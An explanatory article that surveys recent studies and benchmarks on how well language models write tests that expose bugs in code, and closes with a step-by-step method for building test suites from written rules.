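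Finding an input that exposes a bug is difficult even for a model that knows the program is wrong. *VIBEPASS* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 173 wrong programs for 76 algorithm problems, each of which passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The model must supply an input and its expected output. The test succeeds only if the input is valid, the wrong program fails the test and a trusted solution passes it. According to a summary by Salesforce, the company behind the benchmark, 12 models produced valid inputs 86.4% of the time on average, but successful tests only 61.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80%. When the models first had to decide whether the program had a bug at all, the success rate fell to just under 50%.

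Nearly all of the 25-point gap between valid inputs and successful tests came from inputs that didn't trigger the bug. Wrong expected outputs accounted for only about two points. That is probably because contest problems, unlike most ordinary requests for code, state exactly what the program must do, so a capable model can work out the correct output once it has the right input.

### The same code, with different instructions for the test writer

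In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Amin Haeri and Mahdi Ghelichi of TD Bank examined the effect of incomplete requests. They used short requests for small functions, such as one to split a sum of money or one to parse a Roman numeral. For each of eight main tasks, they also wrote four or five rules defining the correct behavior, including how to handle bad input.

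Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three drafts each for every task. They saw the request but not the rules. Of the 48 drafts, 30 were buggy according to a hidden set of hand-written tests. Here is one of them:

```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

The function is supposed to force a number into a range, so `clamp(15, 0, 10)` correctly returns 10. It also returns 10 for `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, but the rules require an error there because the lower limit is above the upper one.

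Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the drafts without seeing the code. In the main comparison, it always wrote as many tests as the task had rules, and only its instructions changed. The coding model received the failing tests and repaired its draft, and the hidden tests checked the result. The table also includes several variations on this setup.

| Instructions to the test writer | Buggy drafts caught, of 30 |
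|---|---|
| Write tests | 0 |
| Break the task into behaviors, then test each one | 2 |
| Write twice as many tests | 3 |
| Include invalid inputs, errors and edge cases | 18 |
| Write properties to check on many random inputs | 28 |
| Write tests from the rules, given as a paragraph | 27 |
| Write one test for each rule in a list | 30 |

The plain tests caught nothing because all the bugs were missing checks for bad input, and none of the tests expected an error. Telling the model to include edge cases helped, but mainly with the obvious ones. The resulting tests caught all six drafts that accepted page 0 of a list of results, but only two of the six that accepted a range with its limits reversed. Making a plan without the rules added almost nothing. Most of the benefit came from the information in the rules, since stating them in a plain paragraph worked nearly as well as listing them.

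The tests also affected the repairs. Edge-prompted tests caught 18 of the 30 buggy drafts, but the coding model fully repaired only 11 of them, because it fixed only the failures it was shown. With one test per rule, it repaired all 30. The share of correct programs rose from 38% without tests to 60% with edge-prompted tests and 100% with rule-based ones.

The 30 buggy drafts come from only five of the eight tasks. All six drafts for each of those five tasks were wrong, and none of the drafts for the other three was wrong. Because drafts for the same task shared the same outcome, Haeri and Ghelichi base their significance test on tasks instead of drafts. Over 18 tasks of this kind, rule-based tests led to more correct programs than edge-prompted tests on nine and tied on the other nine.

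The 18 in the table is not very stable. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran the same comparison on the same 30 drafts through a different service, edge-prompted tests by Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30, while those by Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, caught half. Across six test writers, edge-prompted tests caught between 50% and 100% of the buggy drafts, and rule-based tests caught between 93% and 100%. The rules never made a test writer worse, but how much they helped depended heavily on the model and the run.

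### Wrong answers to questions nobody asked

A test writer who has to guess the right answer can also produce tests that reject correct programs. Haeri and Ghelichi measured this on three trickier tasks outside the main eight. Edge-prompted tests rejected correct code in 33% of the checks, and rule-based tests never did.

The whole 33% seems to come from a single input. One task converts a positive whole number into the name of a spreadsheet column, so that 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. All three of the test writer's edge-prompted test sets for this task included `excel_column(0)` and expected an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string. The specification covers only positive numbers, so either response is acceptable, and a test that requires one of them can reject a correct solution. The 33% is one task out of three, so it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in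 general.

The property-based tests contained a similar mistake. They caught bugs almost as well as the rules did, but two of the 15 sets rejected the reference solution for Roman numerals because it accepts IIII as 4. The rules forbid only characters that aren't Roman numerals. Many programmers would also reject IIII, since 4 is usually written IV, but the request doesn't specify whether it is valid.

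Having a model write the rules moves the guesswork to an earlier step. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote rules from the request alone, tests based on them caught 47% of the buggy drafts. Its rules for `clamp` covered equal limits but not reversed ones. A prompt that stressed errors and boundaries raised the catch rate to 100%, but false rejections rose from zero to 33%. The model could list the edge cases without knowing what the requester wanted in each. For example, one new rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so the tests rejected programs that accepted "iv".

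### Was the coding model treated fairly?

The coding model never saw the rules that the hidden tests were based on. Returning an empty list when someone splits money among zero people is defensible, and the request didn't forbid it. Many of the 30 "bugs" are therefore disagreements with rules that only one test writer had read, so it's not surprising that this writer found them. All of them also involve inputs that are invalid under the rules. The drafts made no mistakes with the valid degenerate inputs in the main tasks, such as an empty list of intervals to merge.

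Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the rule-based tests did better than tests from a writer who had been told to try edge cases, not a naive one. They add that the hidden tests go beyond the rules. On four additional tasks, rule-based tests caught only 9 of 12 buggy drafts, which couldn't happen if the rules and the hidden tests were identical. Finally, they say they set out to measure how much a specification helps, not whether it does.

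The last reply is the best one. The first doesn't meet the objection, because a reminder to test edge cases contains no information about the right answers. The second shows only that the rules and the hidden tests don't fully overlap.

They also repeated the experiment with correct answers written by others. Models had to rebuild functions from existing libraries or follow published standards, such as the format of internet addresses. The requests again left out the edge cases.

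| Source of the right answers | Buggy drafts caught: edge-prompted | Buggy drafts caught: rule-based | Correct drafts rejected: edge-prompted | Correct drafts rejected: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard library | 83% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| Two machine-learning and language libraries | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| A library for version numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Published standards and conventions | 32% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

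The 68% rejection rate in the first row is more worrying than the 100% in the third, because it is based on 17 correct drafts rather than only two. The tests had wrong expected outputs for details such as how the library shortens text with extra spaces, so they failed programs that matched Python's behavior exactly.

These checks counter the suspicion that the researchers chose peculiar rules to suit their method, but they support the objection that the coding model lacked the information. In an earlier version, the requests named the library function, and the models reproduced its behavior almost perfectly. Evidently the models could produce the required edge-case behavior, but the later requests didn't make clear that it was required.

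In the experiment with published standards, asking the model for more tests also soon stopped helping. Haeri and Ghelichi had the model write eight separate test sets for each task, prompting it for edge cases each time, and pooled them. One set caught nine of the 29 buggy drafts and two sets caught 15, but the other six caught no more. The model kept testing the same obvious inputs, so its chance of trying the ones it had missed stayed at or near zero however many tests it wrote.

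Rule-based tests lose their advantage on well-specified problems. Haeri and Ghelichi included eight tasks whose difficulty lies in the algorithm, and they found no bugs in 45 valid submissions. On their 24 HumanEval tasks, rule-based tests caught 13 of the 22 wrong programs and edge-prompted tests caught 14. Writing out the rules therefore helps when a request has gaps, but adds little when the description already has clear wording and worked examples.

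### Triggering a fault without detecting it

In BlindSpotEval, the expected answers in the tests were fairly good. When Shi, Luo and colleagues altered what a function returned, the tests detected 84% of the changes they could have detected. But the models could read the function, which the study treated as correct, so the models only had to write down what the code does, an approach that fails when the code is wrong.

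Hamidi and colleagues studied models that write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 programs for HumanEval and three other benchmarks. Half of the programs came from task descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. Of all the programs, 73,785 behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input.

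Most of these faults were easy to expose. The researchers excluded 43,272 programs as trivial because at least a quarter of the available tests exposed the fault. From the rest, they kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066. The results below therefore apply to hard faults, not typical ones, which almost any test suite would find.

A model then wrote a large pool of tests for each faulty program. The researchers built each test suite by drawing tests at random from this pool until the suite matched the whole pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They built 100 suites for each combination of measure and program.

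| Suites chosen for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1–2% |

The tests included a triggering input for about a third of the faults, but in nearly all those cases they accepted the wrong output and missed the fault. The choice of measure made little difference, because coverage is measured without checking outputs against expected answers.

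A mutation score depends on the tests' expected outputs, but wrong expected outputs can raise it. Haeri and Ghelichi give the example of a task that formats a duration as text. The rules require "1h" for exactly one hour, but the edge-prompted tests expected "1h 0m 0s". Those tests killed all 18 mutants of the reference solution, while the rule-based tests killed only 14, even though the edge-prompted tests also reject the correct program.

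The 1 to 2% is probably lower than it would be in careful practice. Hamidi and colleagues used a test-writing tool with its default settings, which include a loop that revises unsatisfactory tests. In a related study, some of the same researchers changed this loop to repair only tests that didn't compile. They point out that many such tools treat the code as correct and so can't reveal its faults. If the default loop also revises tests that fail on the faulty program, it removes the tests that would have detected the fault.

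Hamidi and colleagues also tried to improve the expected answers. They took the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code and had the model write new expected answers from the task description. For suites chosen by mutation score, the share of faults detected rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The biggest gain was from 1% to 28.6%, for programs by GPT-5 mini on one benchmark. For suites chosen by coverage, they report no change, which they attribute to only the expected answers being new. That explanation isn't convincing, because detection depends on the expected answers, and only the expected answers were new in the suites that improved, too.

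The model usually gave an answer that did not expose the fault, even when it was given an input that could reveal the fault and was not shown the faulty code. This may be partly because half of the programs had vague descriptions. If a description allows two readings and the reference solution follows one, a model that follows the other hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Tests written after the code

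*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) isolates the effect of showing the test writer the code. The researchers collected faulty programs by the same five models on three benchmarks and kept the one that was hardest to detect for each task, if at most half of the benchmark's own tests exposed it. They excluded programs that crashed, so the sample could include a function that silently returns a wrong number but not one that divides by zero.

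In one condition, the model wrote its tests in the same conversation where it had produced the faulty program, as people usually do with a coding assistant. In the other, it started a new conversation with only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model had the code in view and 25% when it didn't. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

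Once a model has seen the code, it makes little use of the description. Tests written from the description alone detected 13.2 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from both the description and the code. Tests written from the code alone detected only 1.9 points fewer than tests written from both. Even tests written from a deliberately vague description alone detected more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

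Konstantinou and colleagues ruled out the number of tests and line coverage as explanations for why tests written from the description detected more faults. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its own tests raised their number from 4,374 to 7,789, but they detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description. Line coverage was above 95% with nearly every method. Tests written from the description detected more faults even though they often triggered fewer, which leaves the expected answers as the most likely cause, although the researchers did not directly measure whether those answers were correct.

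Rules seem to protect a test writer from this influence. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated part of their experiment with 24 buggy drafts, this time including the code in the prompt. Tests written from a request for edge cases caught seven of the drafts without the code and none with it. Tests written from rules caught all 24 both times. A rule that reversed limits must raise an error contradicts the buggy code, whereas a bare request for edge cases lets the model assume the code's behavior is intended.

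Bad tests can also hinder a model that uses them to repair a program. In a Salesforce study, models repaired fewer programs when they had a test than when they knew only that a bug existed. Tests that miss the fault appear to mislead the model. So when a coding agent writes a function, tests it and reports that all tests pass, its report is only weak evidence that the function is correct.

### Tests that almost any program passes

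When a working program already exists, test writers can run it to get the expected outputs instead of guessing them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the FFmpeg video software. A model receives the finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. An agent creates the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording its behavior. The typical task has 770 tests.

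A recorded answer can still be useless if the test checks too little of it. For example, if a test for the maximum function checks only that the result for [1, 2, 3] is a number, a program that always returns 0 passes. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found such tests by running them on a program that does nothing useful. On average, it passed 18.5% of a task's tests.

They then added a checker that flags three kinds of weak test: those that only check that the program finished without an error, those that look for a very short piece of text in the output, and those that accept any of several results. The agent has to revise the flagged tests. This cut the dummy's average to 3.7%, and they deleted the remaining tests that the dummy passed.

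The stricter tests lowered the scores of four models by 20 to 30 percentage points but did not change their order. In this case, the weak tests had overstated how much of each program the models could rebuild but had still identified the best model.

The check takes little effort because it needs no correct solutions and no understanding of the task. The dummy exposes tests that can hardly fail, but not inputs the tests leave out. Finding those gaps requires running the tests on wrong programs that are nearly right. For example, a test that expects 3 as the maximum of [1, 2, 3] rejects a program that always returns 0, but it accepts the faulty maximum function that starts from 0 and returns 0 instead of -2 for [-5, -2].

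### Building a test suite, step by step

These experiments and the earlier retesting studies suggest the following order of work for testing a function, such as one that averages a list.

1. Write down which inputs are valid and what the function should do at each edge, before anyone writes the code. For the average, this means choosing between None and an error for the empty list. The rules about errors and limits should come first. With a single rule per task, Haeri and Ghelichi's tests caught 70% of the buggy drafts if it was a rule about bad input and none if it described ordinary behavior.

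2. Go through the arguments one at a time, as BlindSpotEval does, and list null, empty, zero, negative and the values around each limit. Cross out the inputs that the description forbids. If it leaves a case open, either add a rule to the description or leave the case out of the tests. The list is only a start. For the maximum function it would contain null and an empty list, and the tester would still have to think of a list with only negative numbers.

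3. Have the tests written from the rules by a person or model that hasn't seen the code. With a coding assistant, that means opening a new conversation. Each rule needs more than one input. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a list had to be cut into chunks whose size was at least 1. The test tried size 0, which the faulty program already rejected, and so missed the bug at size −1.

4. Take the expected answers from a trusted program if there is one. Otherwise a person should check them, especially at the edges, where models guess. Then run the tests on several correct programs that work in different ways. If one of them fails, either the expected answer is wrong or the test demands something that the description doesn't. Running the reference solution would have exposed the mistaken test for `excel_column(0)` at once.

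5. Run the tests on programs that are known to be wrong. Start with one that does nothing, and strengthen or delete any test it passes. Then use wrong programs written by models, which were the best guide to useful tests on HumanEval. When one of these passes the whole suite, find an input that separates it from a correct program and add that input.

6. Add random inputs, which cost little once there is a trusted program to supply the answers, and large inputs if speed matters. Measure coverage last, to find code that no test has executed. A high figure at this stage is no reason to skip the other steps.

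Most of the human effort goes into the first step, but that effort can be small. A model could draft most of the 38 rules for Haeri and Ghelichi's eight main tasks, and by the researchers' count a person had to add or correct only five. Without those five, the tests caught fewer than half of the buggy drafts.
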